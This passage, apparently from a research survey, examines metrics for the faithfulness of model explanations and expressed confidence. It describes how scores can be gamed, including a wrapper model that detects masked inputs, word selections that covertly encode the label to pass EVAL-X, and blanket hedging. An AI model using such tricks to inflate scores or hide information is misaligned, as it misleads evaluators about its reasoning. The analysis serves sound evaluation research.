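An observer may also predict poorly from a faithful explanation. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and truthfully explains that it compared their weights. The observer must then predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't help unless the observer knows what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues use this example, from earlier work, to argue for keeping the related question close to the original. In their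 own data, NSG fell as the two questions became less similar.

For the Qwen models, short explanations written for the user had a higher NSG than the chains of thought, which were about five times as long. NSG can't show whether the chains were less faithful or the observers just had more trouble finding the relevant parts.

Finally, an average over many predictions is a poor way to find a rare influence. Suppose a patient's sex changes a model's diagnosis in 2% of the test pairs, but the model's explanations never mention sex. The omission can lower the observers' accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and good explanations of the other features could easily offset that. The model could then have a high NSG even though its explanations omit the one influence an auditor was looking for.

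## Checking scores for expressed uncertainty

Calibration measures how well a language model's expressed confidence matches the correctness of its answers, while faithful uncertainty measures how well that expressed confidence matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the answers are right. A model can score perfectly on one and badly on the other.

### Two targets

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin b with the share of its answers that are right:

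ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy(b) − confidence(b) |

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N the total. Zero is the best score.

For faithful uncertainty, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split a response into n assertions and score it by

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ | decisiveness(A) − confidence(A) |

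Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give to assertion A, judging only by the wording. "He was born in 1961" is more decisive than "I think he was born in 1961". To estimate the model's internal confidence, they ask it the same question k = 20 more times:

confidence(A) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict A) / k

If five of the 20 new answers give a different year, confidence is 0.75.

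Suppose a model answers 100 questions, always says "70%", and gets 70 right. Its ECE is 0. On half of the questions, 95% of its repeated answers agree with the first one, and it gets 45 of these 50 right. On the other half, only 25% agree, and it gets 25 right. The stated 70% differs from the agreement rate by 0.25 on the first half and 0.45 on the second, so the model's average faithfulness is 0.65. A user also can't tell from the stated confidence which half a question belongs to. If the model said "95%" on the first half and "25%" on the second, its faithfulness would be 1, but its ECE would rise to 0.15, because it gets 90% and 50% of them right.

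*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) measures whether a model's stated confidence follows its accuracy or the consistency of its repeated answers more closely. The paper subtracts the correlation between confidence and consistency from the correlation between confidence and accuracy, so a positive result means that confidence follows accuracy more closely.

Average faithfulness depends heavily on a model's confidence. A model that always answers decisively scores 0.9 if its internal confidence averages 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, weight the bins equally, and call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that always answers decisively then scores about 0.5. Models with no special instructions scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. The best score, 0.70, came from Gemini Ultra when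 the prompt asked it to hedge uncertain answers.

### What repeated answers can miss

Yona and colleagues checked their confidence estimates on 100 examples by labelling the contradictions themselves, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.97. This shows that the judging model can recognise a contradiction, but not that agreement among answers is a good measure of internal confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement and internal confidence are related but do not always match.

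Ambiguous questions can make a good faithfulness score misleading. A model asked for the capital of Bolivia may alternate between Sucre, the constitutional capital, and La Paz, the seat of government. Its confidence in either answer is then about 0.5, although it may reliably identify each city's role. "I'm not sure" would score well but wrongly suggest that the model lacks this information. Yona and colleagues left out ambiguous questions to avoid this problem.

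Repeated answers can also agree even though the question is ambiguous. In "Is Springfield in the United States?", "Springfield" could refer to dozens of towns, but the answer is nearly always yes. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) calls this suppression, and calls the reverse error inflation, where answers differ between interpretations that mean the same thing. The paper proposes measuring ambiguity from a question's plausible interpretations, without generating answers. According to *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), methods that estimate a model's total uncertainty get significantly worse when questions are ambiguous.

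The sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, also affects the estimate. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the first answer's share rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at 2. The faithfulness score therefore changes even though the model's weights and original answer stay the same. Using the same temperature for every model doesn't necessarily make comparisons fair, because *UBench* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates, found that the effect of changing the temperature varies between models.

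### Tasks with known probabilities

You can't tell from a single right or wrong answer how likely the model was to be right. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing three small worlds, about peer review, credit risk and a leak of confidential information, in which they can calculate the exact probability of each outcome.

In the leak task, an AI worker files a report under a random string of letters. Half of the time, it replaces the letter at a certain position with a secret one-letter tag. An auditor knows only that the tag is one of m letters. If the letter at that position is among them, the probability that the worker hid the tag is

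½ / (½ + ½ × m/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

With eight possible letters, this value is 0.765, so the evaluator can compare a model's report of 0.9 with that number instead of with a yes or no.

Dai and colleagues used these worlds to test calibration metrics, including multicalibration error, which measures calibration within subgroups such as theoretical papers or companies in one sector. When they scored the true probabilities, which have zero real error, the estimate was still above zero at every sample size. Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) has the same problem. If a model gives 50% confidence on ten questions and has a 50% chance of answering each correctly, the gap between its confidence and its observed accuracy still averages about 12 percentage points. A small ECE, or a small difference in ECE between two models, may therefore be noise.

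These are known probabilities of events in the task, so they provide ground truth for calibration metrics. But a model could correctly report 0.765 even if its internal confidence were different. Real questions rarely have exact probabilities. ChaosNLI, a dataset of ambiguous sentence pairs, approximates them by collecting many people's judgments of each pair, but Dai and colleagues point out that these estimates depend on the number of annotators and their instructions.

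### Three ways of asking

If a model's stated confidence reflects a stable internal state, it shouldn't depend much on how the request is worded. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and a pass scored 0.

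Before running the study, they set 0.60 as the minimum correlation for treating the formats as equivalent. The actual correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

The correlations are low partly because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, and numbers that barely vary can't correlate strongly with anything. But the models' responses were also inconsistent. With these points, answering scores higher on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, and at 90% it earns an average of 0.7 points. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had claimed at least 90%. Unless they failed to work out when a pass was worthwhile, the stated number, the decision to pass, or both must misrepresent their confidence.

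### Human ratings of hedging words

To score confidence expressed in words, the evaluator has to decide how much certainty a phrase such as "highly likely" conveys. Yona and colleagues had a language model score 100 hedged answers and averaged the scores for each phrase. The averages generally agreed with the probabilities people gave such phrases in a survey.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check on 300 hedged answers without averaging the scores first. The original scoring setup correlated with the survey at only 0.21. A new prompt and judging model reached 0.67, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) later reached 0.88 with a newer judge. Averaging probably hid many errors in the first check. Yona and colleagues' finding that unprompted models don't hedge should still hold, because detecting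 a complete absence of hedges doesn't require a precise scorer.

A model might also use a word consistently but differently from people. If it writes "perhaps" only when its internal confidence is about 0.9, a user could learn to read the word that way, but a scorer based on human ratings would give the model a lower score. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for such consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence over all the sentences containing it, then used this average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences.

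The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different dataset. Most models ranked phrases in a fairly similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Leaving out sentences with no hedge lowered the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27.

Liu and Cohan conclude that models don't apply even their own vocabulary consistently, which may be a little harsh. If a model uses "probably" for everything from 0.5 to 0.9, the word's average will be lower on a hard dataset, where more cases fall near 0.5, even if the model uses the word the same way. For most models, the averages did rise and fall with accuracy across datasets.

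### Which internal signal?

Repeated answers are only one way to estimate internal confidence. Gani and colleagues compared three estimates on the same chains of thought. Sampling consistency restarts the model at a given step and measures how often the new text is consistent with the original. DeepConf measures how strongly the model favours particular next words. RCC combines word probabilities with the model's hidden states and carries confidence over from earlier steps.

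| Internal signal | Faithfulness of DeepSeek-R1-8B | Faithfulness of QwQ-32B | Correlation between decisiveness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.210 |
| DeepConf | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.445 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.163 |

DeepSeek is more faithful according to the first two signals, and QwQ according to the third. (The correlations are for single steps, averaged over models, tasks and prompts.)

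Some of this disagreement is about scale. DeepConf's raw values have no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide them by 8 and cap the result at 1. Dividing by 10 instead would turn a confidence of 0.80 into 0.64 and change the faithfulness score without any change in the model. The correlations also disagree, though they depend much less on scale. DeepConf's correlation is the highest, probably because DeepConf follows the local wording of the text, as Gani and colleagues note, and the hedges are part of that wording. That makes DeepConf a rather weak check on whether the hedges reflect anything deeper than the wording.

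Liu and colleagues also tried other estimates of confidence. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with a plain prompt on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, cMFG was 0.55 using repeated answers, 0.17 using the probability of the answer's text, and 0.01 using the probability that the model gave to its answer being true. They chose repeated answers partly because the alternatives matched the hedging poorly. But the score is supposed to test this match, so choosing an estimate because it matches the hedging makes the test easier to pass.

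The lowest scores may also be weak evidence about the alternatives. One method averages 20 stated confidences, and its cMFG was between 0.02 and 0.10 for every model. If these averages nearly all fall into one bin and the empty bins count as zero, the score must be close to zero. Gani and colleagues warn that empty bins can make cMFG unstable, and use a modified version, cMFG*, that covers only the range of confidence a model uses.

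An internal signal can also be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal activity to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. For factual questions, the probes did better than chance very early in the network. But in nine of 11 cases, a classifier that only counted the words in the question did at least as well as these early probes. The probes may therefore have detected that a question was about something obscure, rather than how sure the model was.

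### Longer answers

Many benchmarks evaluate an uncertainty score by its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, which requires a way to mark each answer right or wrong. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that the marking can favour certain uncertainty scores.

A score that multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer makes longer answers look less certain. If each word has a probability of 0.9, a three-word answer gets 0.73 and a ten-word answer gets 0.35. Long answers can also be marked wrong when they are correct. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, gives an F1 of only 0.29, because five of the six words aren't in the reference. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the answer counts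 as wrong. The evaluation then treats the answer's low probability as a successful prediction of a mistake, even though the model didn't make one.

Random marking errors do less damage. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, Santilli and colleagues' derivation simplifies to

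measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.71 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.64. Both measured values are too low, but their order is right. When the errors and the score both depend on length, the order can change.

To see how much this matters in practice, Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of marking answers. Answer length alone was competitive as an uncertainty score when answers were marked by word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when language models judged them. On 450 answers, these judges also agreed with people more than the other marking methods did. Santilli and colleagues recommend using them, provided that evaluators first check them against human labels for the task. Human labels for chains of thought have a similar problem,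 because a metric could do well on them by detecting wrong answers.

Faithful uncertainty doesn't depend on correctness, so it avoids this bias. It may have a similar one, because Yona and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used one language model to score the hedges and to judge whether repeated answers agree. If that model were more likely to label answers as contradictory when one was hedged, the scores for decisiveness and confidence would fall together, and the response would look more faithful than it was. Yona and colleagues' correlation of 0.97 suggests that such errors were rare in their data.

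### Scores for saying nothing

A model can get an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this on 842 questions for which they had all three signals. The models' stated confidence had the lowest ECE, at 0.037, against 0.050 for the probes and 0.070 for agreement among repeated answers, but it was the worst of the three at separating right answers from wrong ones.

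Their calibration procedure probably explains much of the low ECE. They first adjusted the stated confidences for each model and task. If stated confidence contains little information about correctness, the best adjustment moves every value towards the average accuracy. Without this step, models that were right 28% of the time and usually claimed 90% or more would have had a very high ECE.

The equivalent trick for cMFG is to hedge everything. If internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always uses the same decisiveness d scores

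cMFG = 1 − ( d² + (1 − d)² ) / 2

This is 0.5 for d = 1, but 0.75 for d = ½. So a model that began every answer with "there's an even chance that" would beat every score that Yona and colleagues reported. They also give 0.5 as the baseline for random decisiveness, but that is right only if decisiveness is always either 0 or 1. If it is spread evenly over the whole range, the baseline is 0.67. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) likewise treats 0.5 as the score for decisiveness unrelated to confidence, and puts current models at 0.5 to 0.7, but a model that always hedged to the same degree could get any score in that range.

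This makes MetaFaith's results harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues told models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence and gave them examples of hedging phrases. On PopQA, this raised GPT-4o-Mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.75. The examples alone raised it to about 0.69, so most of the gain didn't require any mention of self-awareness. The phrases came with probabilities from the survey that Liu and colleagues had used to choose their hedge scorer, which must have helped too. The cMFG scores can't show whether the models hedged everything equally. It would help to also report a rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, because a constant hedge can't raise it.

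People preferred the MetaFaith responses to ordinary hedged ones, with a win rate of 83%. They couldn't see the models' internal confidence, though, so this is better evidence that the hedging was plausible than that it was faithful.

Gani and colleagues' cMFG* makes blanket hedging less rewarding for confident models, but it gives high scores to confident models that are always decisive. On a set of difficult maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average decisiveness of 0.97 and an average internal confidence of 0.94, and scored 0.91. It would get roughly the same score by sounding certain every time, even if its wording had no connection to its confidence in a particular step. A version of the same model trained on long chains of thought hedged more but was not much less confident, and its score fell to 0.78.

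### What proper scoring rules fix

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score for reporting the true probability. The Brier score is one example. If a model reports a probability q of being right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't, the score is (q − y)², and lower is better. When the true chance is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

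The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the best choice is q = p, and hedging makes the score worse. Logarithmic loss is also proper. ProbabilityBench subtracts the loss that the true probabilities would receive from the model's loss, which leaves only the part that a better report could have avoided.

Averaged over many questions, the Brier score has three components:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

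Reliability is calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the reports separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy. A model that always reports its average accuracy has perfect reliability but zero resolution. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, 0.064 against 0.032. It also had the best Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, although its ECE was worse.

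The 100 questions from the earlier example show what this fixes:

| What the model states | ECE | Average faithfulness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 50% every time | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 100% every time | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The agreement among its repeated answers (95% or 25%) | 0.15 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Its real accuracy on each half (90% or 50%) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

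The Brier score ranks the last strategy clearly above a constant 70%, which ECE can't do, but it also ranks that strategy above the perfectly faithful one. When a model's internal confidence is badly calibrated, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for correcting that confidence rather than reporting it. Users who only want to know whether to trust an answer should be happy with the correction, but researchers who want to know the model's internal state would lose information.

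Even a report that does well on every column may not come from the model's internal state. A model could learn to give a low number for questions about obscure film directors, just as the word-counting classifier could predict disagreement from the question alone. One could test for this by adapting Mayne and colleagues' exchange of explanations between models. If another model's stated confidence matched the first model's repeated answers as well as the first model's own did, the match would be no evidence that the first model's report came from its internal state.

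## Raising a score without a more faithful explanation

In an adversarial test of a faithfulness metric, the tester tries to raise the score as high as possible without making the explanation more faithful. If the score rises, the metric must be responding to something other than faithfulness. The tester can change the explanation, the model or the settings of the metric.

### An explanation that marks everything

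The simplest way to raise a score is to use a useless explanation that the metric rates highly. Average drop, a metric for image attributions, multiplies each pixel by its importance, which lies between 0 and 1, and measures how far the network's confidence falls, with a smaller drop counting as better. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) tested this metric with Fake-CAM, a map that gives the top-left pixel an importance of 0 and every other pixel 1, which leaves the image practically unchanged. On one network, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for the best real method.

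Their replacement, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of three numbers: 1 minus the average drop, 1 minus the map's average importance, and a measure of whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is. Fake-CAM's average importance is almost 1, which makes the second number almost 0, so Fake-CAM scored 0.01 out of 100.

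ADCC has a similar weakness. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, built HalfCAM, which gives every pixel an importance of 0.5 except two, which get 0 and 1. This roughly halves the brightness of the image. If the network's confidence didn't fall at all, the score would be

ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75

Real methods had ADCC scores between 0.70 and 0.77 in Poppi and colleagues' tests on a network called ResNet-18. On 1,000 photographs, HalfCAM's scores were comparable with those of real methods. When Domeniconi and colleagues replaced average drop with ROAD, HalfCAM scored low, because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels and nearly all the pixels in HalfCAM's map tie. The new metric also gave low scores to the other useless maps they tried. ADCC had passed the same kind of test with the useless map its designers tried, however,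 so a different useless map might still score well on the new metric.

### A model that recognises the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, left the explanations alone and changed the model. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both require the model to read texts with words missing, which look so unlike ordinary texts that a second model can learn to spot them. The attack has four steps:

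1. Run an attribution method on a trained classifier, and take the top 10% of words in each training text as the explanation.
2. Make two more versions of each text, one with only the explanation and one with everything else.
3. Train a detector to recognise which version it is reading and, for the two masked versions, which label the classifier predicted. With two labels, that makes five cases.
4. Put the detector in front of the classifier. If the input is an ordinary text, return the classifier's own output. If it is an explanation alone, give the predicted label a probability of 1. If the explanation is missing, give that label a probability of 0.

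On ordinary texts, the wrapped classifier should make the same predictions as before, with the same explanations. (LIME itself queries the model on texts with words deleted, so its explanations stay the same only if it queries the original classifier inside the wrapper.) These are the results on film reviews, where the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better in every column:

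| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

With the wrapper, random words scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, above every unmodified method. The paper reports the same numbers for random words on a second dataset, BoolQ, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The finding doesn't depend on either row, because on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the wrapper raised the score of random words from 0.10 to 0.75, while the best unmodified method scored 0.31.

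The sum has a maximum of 1. With m for the probability of the predicted label, x for the text and e for the explanation:

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = [ m(x) − m(x without e) ] + [ m(e alone) − m(x) ] = m(e alone) − m(x without e)

Both probabilities are between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1. The probability for the original text cancels out, so the sum depends only on the masked texts, which the wrapper controls. How the total divides between comprehensiveness and sufficiency does depend on the original probability. If m(x) is 0.9, comprehensiveness can reach 0.9 but sufficiency only 0.1.

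This limit partly explains why sufficiency barely rose for the real methods. The detector's mistakes must also have kept it low, because two of the four values stayed below zero, and a perfect detector would make sufficiency 1 − m(x), which is never negative. On the film reviews, the detectors were right 85% to 94% of the time.

The explanation can't have become a better account of the prediction on the original review, because the wrapped model runs the same classifier on the same words as before. Someone could still defend the new scores as correct, since deleting the explanation does change the wrapped model's output. But when the explanation was random words, the detector had learned to recognise texts with random gaps, so deleting almost any tenth of the review would probably have had the same effect.

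### Words chosen as a code

Some classifiers have one part that selects a few words and a second part that predicts the label from those words alone. The first part can determine the label itself and encode it in the selection, for example by selecting a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one. The selection still looks like a faithful rationale, because the second part receives nothing else.

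*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced EVAL-X to detect such codes. A separate evaluator model learns to predict the true label from texts with random words masked, so it is used to masked texts. It then predicts the label from only the selected words. The evaluator never learned the code, so a comma should give it little information about the label. Hsia and colleagues count a code as detected if the evaluator's accuracy is more than 10% below the classifier's.

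They got past this check in two ways. First, they took the classifier's prediction and selected the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, just inside the limit for a classifier with 92.5% accuracy. With 100 words, it was right 92.4% of the time. Second, they queried the evaluator and selected any single word that made it give the predicted label, so its accuracy exactly equalled the classifier's. When they had no access to the evaluator, they trained four approximations of it and took a majority vote, which worked with 50 or more words.

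The first method is less of a cheat than the second, because words typical of negative reviews are real evidence that a review is negative, and EVAL-X tests whether the selected words justify the label. But the classifier may not have used those words, since the method uses nothing from the classifier except its answer. A high EVAL-X score is therefore reasonable evidence that an explanation contains relevant words, but weak evidence that it is faithful.

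Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a more precise definition. An explanation encodes the label if the choice of what to show carries information about the label beyond the values shown. In their example, a, b and c are coin flips. If c is 1, the label matches a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it matches b 90% of the time. An explanation limited to one feature could show a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. The evaluator doesn't know this rule, so when it sees "a = 1", it gives the label 1 a probability of only 0.7. EVAL-X can also score explanations by the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the true label, and higher is better:

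- Showing whichever of a and b matters: 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.44
- Always showing c: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Showing all three: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33

The encoding explanation scores higher than the one that always shows c, although it hides the feature that determined what to show. Showing everything scores higher still, which fits a theorem by Puli and colleagues that no encoding explanation can achieve the best possible EVAL-X score. The theorem offers limited reassurance because people usually want short explanations. It is also compatible with the attack by Hsia and colleagues, who used accuracy, which gives full credit even when the evaluator is only 51% confident.

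Puli and colleagues prove that their metric, STRIPE-X, ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. This ranking may be too strict. An explanation that always shows the first word of a review can't encode anything, so it would outrank a highly informative explanation that encodes slightly.

### Written explanations that mention everything

A written explanation can score higher by mentioning more of the question. The counterfactual edit test only requires the explanation to mention an inserted word that changed the answer, so a model that repeats the whole question as its explanation always passes.

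Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, turn this into a definition. A metric is α-gameable if some model can score α even though whether its explanations mention a word is statistically independent of whether the word influenced the answer. They prove a result for each of four metrics, all of which have a maximum of 1:

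| Metric | What it measures | Highest score without any link |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | Share of influential insertions that the explanations mention | 1 |
| CCT | Correlation between mentions and the shift in the answer's probabilities | 0 |
| phi-CCT | Correlation between mentions and whether the answer changed | 0 |
| F-AUROC | How well mentions separate influential insertions from others, over several explanation lengths | 0.5 |

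The proof for the counterfactual test uses a model that answers at random and repeats its input. The proofs for the two correlations rely on the fact that independent quantities have a correlation of zero once there is enough data.

These theorems rule out only explanations in which whether a word is mentioned has no link to how much it influences the answer, and a model can produce such a link without using any information about how it reached its answer. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, a sentence says that a teacher wants her class to enjoy a field trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the model's answer, and its explanation mentioned the word, but anyone might have guessed that such an odd word mattered. In another example, inserting "greyish" before "building" changed the answer just as decisively, and the explanation left it out. A model that mentioned only conspicuous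 words could score above zero on both correlations while omitting every inconspicuous word that changed its answer.

The inserted words are always adjectives or adverbs, so a model could also learn to report influential adjectives and adverbs while omitting influential nouns. It could also report its reasons accurately except where people would disapprove of them. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and claim only that the correlations aren't trivial to game.

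The correlations have the opposite bias from the counterfactual test, because they tend to favour short explanations. Let h be the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, f the share of the other insertions that they mention, and k the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others. Then

phi-CCT = √k × (h − f) / √( (hk + f) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − f) )

For two invented styles of explanation:

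| Style | h | f | Counterfactual test | phi-CCT if half the insertions are influential | phi-CCT if 1.4% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Long | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The 1.4% is the real figure for Qwen2.5-72B on ComVE, a dataset where the model picks the sentence that violates common sense. When influential insertions are that rare, unnecessary mentions outweigh missed ones, and the short style ranks first. The experimenter's choice of words to insert can therefore reverse the ranking. Asking Qwen for concise explanations raised its correlations, though the model could have had just as much information about its reasons when it wrote longer ones.

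F-AUROC removes this dependence. The experimenter asks for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", plots h against f for each, and takes the area under the outer boundary of the points. The two invented styles together would give 0.74, however rare the influential insertions were. But the result describes a model's whole range of explanations, so it can't show whether a particular one is faithful. The area also can't fall below 0.5, so chance variation can only raise the score of a useless set of explanations. This effect should be small here, because 280 of the 20,000 insertions (1.4%) were influential.

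Larger models generally scored higher on all these metrics, the reverse of what Lanham and colleagues found when they measured how much models depend on their chains of thought. Siegel and colleagues warn that on common-sense questions, a capable model's real reasons may coincide with the plausible ones, so it could score well without reporting on itself. Training models to explain themselves could also raise scores in cruder ways, so *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) monitors the length of explanations and the share of words copied from the prompt.

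### Choosing the settings

An evaluator can change the result without changing the model or the explanations, because most metrics need settings that no theory determines, such as the number of features to delete. In the earlier three-word text, A and B are interchangeable and C adds a little. Suppose one attribution ranks the words C, A, B and another ranks them A, B, C. Deleting the top word lowers the model's score by 0.1 for the first attribution and 0 for the second, so the first does better on the metric. Deleting the top two words lowers the score by 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, so the second does better.

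The score depends just as much on the replacement value. A network might recognise a white 0 on a black background partly by its empty centre. If the evaluator paints the centre black, the image doesn't change, so an attribution that marks those pixels gets no credit. If the evaluator paints them white, the digit may look like an 8, and the same attribution scores well.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, deliberately searched for favourable settings. Their metric removes patches of pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the network's output, so a lower score is better. Following common practice, they allowed three patch sizes, three replacements for the removed pixels (two kinds of random noise, and blurring) and a choice of whether to normalise the importance values, which gives 18 combinations.

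On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, replacing uniform noise with blurring was enough to change the winner:

| Attribution method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP went from last to first. On a set of chest X-rays, each of the three methods could rank first under some setting. The attack was less successful elsewhere. Saliency stayed first on ImageNet and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, whichever method the attack was meant to promote.

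The evaluator has more freedom than those failures suggest. The attack looked for settings with a large gap between the promoted method's score and the sum of the others' scores, and the promoted method doesn't necessarily win under those settings. When Wickstrøm and colleagues ranked the methods under every combination of settings, Saliency had the worst average rank on all four datasets, including ImageNet. Other methods must therefore beat it under many settings that the attack didn't select. Yet Saliency came first on three of the four datasets under the settings they took from the literature as a starting point, so an honest researcher using those settings would have reported it as a clear winner.

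They propose reporting the average rank over all reasonable settings. This makes it harder to raise a score through a single choice, but somebody still has to decide which settings are reasonable, and an average over 17 poor settings and one good one may be worse than the good one alone. Shanklin and colleagues advise justifying such choices by the explanation's purpose. The purpose might determine how many features to delete, but it seems unlikely to settle whether to use noise or blurring.

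### Attacks and ordinary use

Ordinary models don't contain a detector for masked inputs, and most developers have no reason to build one. This partly answers the objection that the wrapper raises. Before the attack, comprehensiveness ranked random words last on the film reviews, as a valid metric should. The wrapper reversed its order for the three real methods, but nothing in the experiment by Hsia and colleagues shows that the original order was wrong.

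Ordinary models can react to how unusual a masked input looks, even when no one intends them to. Hooker and colleagues found this, and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) confirms it for pixel-flipping. Encoding can also happen without an attacker. Puli and colleagues asked a language model to select words that explained the sentiment of film reviews, and its selections encoded the label even though the prompt told it not to do this.

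How much the wrapper matters depends on who controls the model. On a public leaderboard, entrants may supply both the model and the explanations, and a lender under audit has similar control. The auditor could look for extreme confidence on damaged texts. After the explanation was removed, the original film-review classifier still gave the predicted label an average probability of 77.7%, and the wrapper cut this to below 5%. A more careful attacker could make a smaller drop that would be harder to notice. Researchers who compare attribution methods on a model they trained themselves face little risk from a wrapper and more from their own choice of settings.

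A successful attack proves that a high score isn't sufficient evidence of a faithful explanation, but it doesn't show how often high scores mislead people in normal use. Suppose 60% of explanations are faithful, and a metric gives a high score to 80% of the faithful ones and 20% of the others. A high-scoring explanation is then faithful with probability 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 86%. If an attacker can make every unfaithful explanation score high, this falls to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.40) = 55%, which is below the original 60%. Published attacks show that this is possible for several popular metrics. They don't show whether the 20% is realistic when nobody is trying to raise the score. To estimate that rate, we need explanations whose faithfulness we already know.

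## Training models and explainers on a faithfulness metric

Training on a faithfulness metric is a useful test of the metric because it can find ways to game it that nobody has thought of. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes unrelated to faithfulness. If the metric tracks faithfulness, explanations that score higher after training should also do better on other sound measures of faithfulness. If only the trained score rises, the model has probably learned something narrower than faithfulness.

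Training can make an explanation more faithful by changing either the explanation or the computation it describes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it described carrying digits but partly used a lookup table. Training could make it mention the lookup table or actually carry digits. Either would be an improvement, so a metric isn't necessarily at fault if training on it changes how the model reaches its answers.

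### FaithMATE

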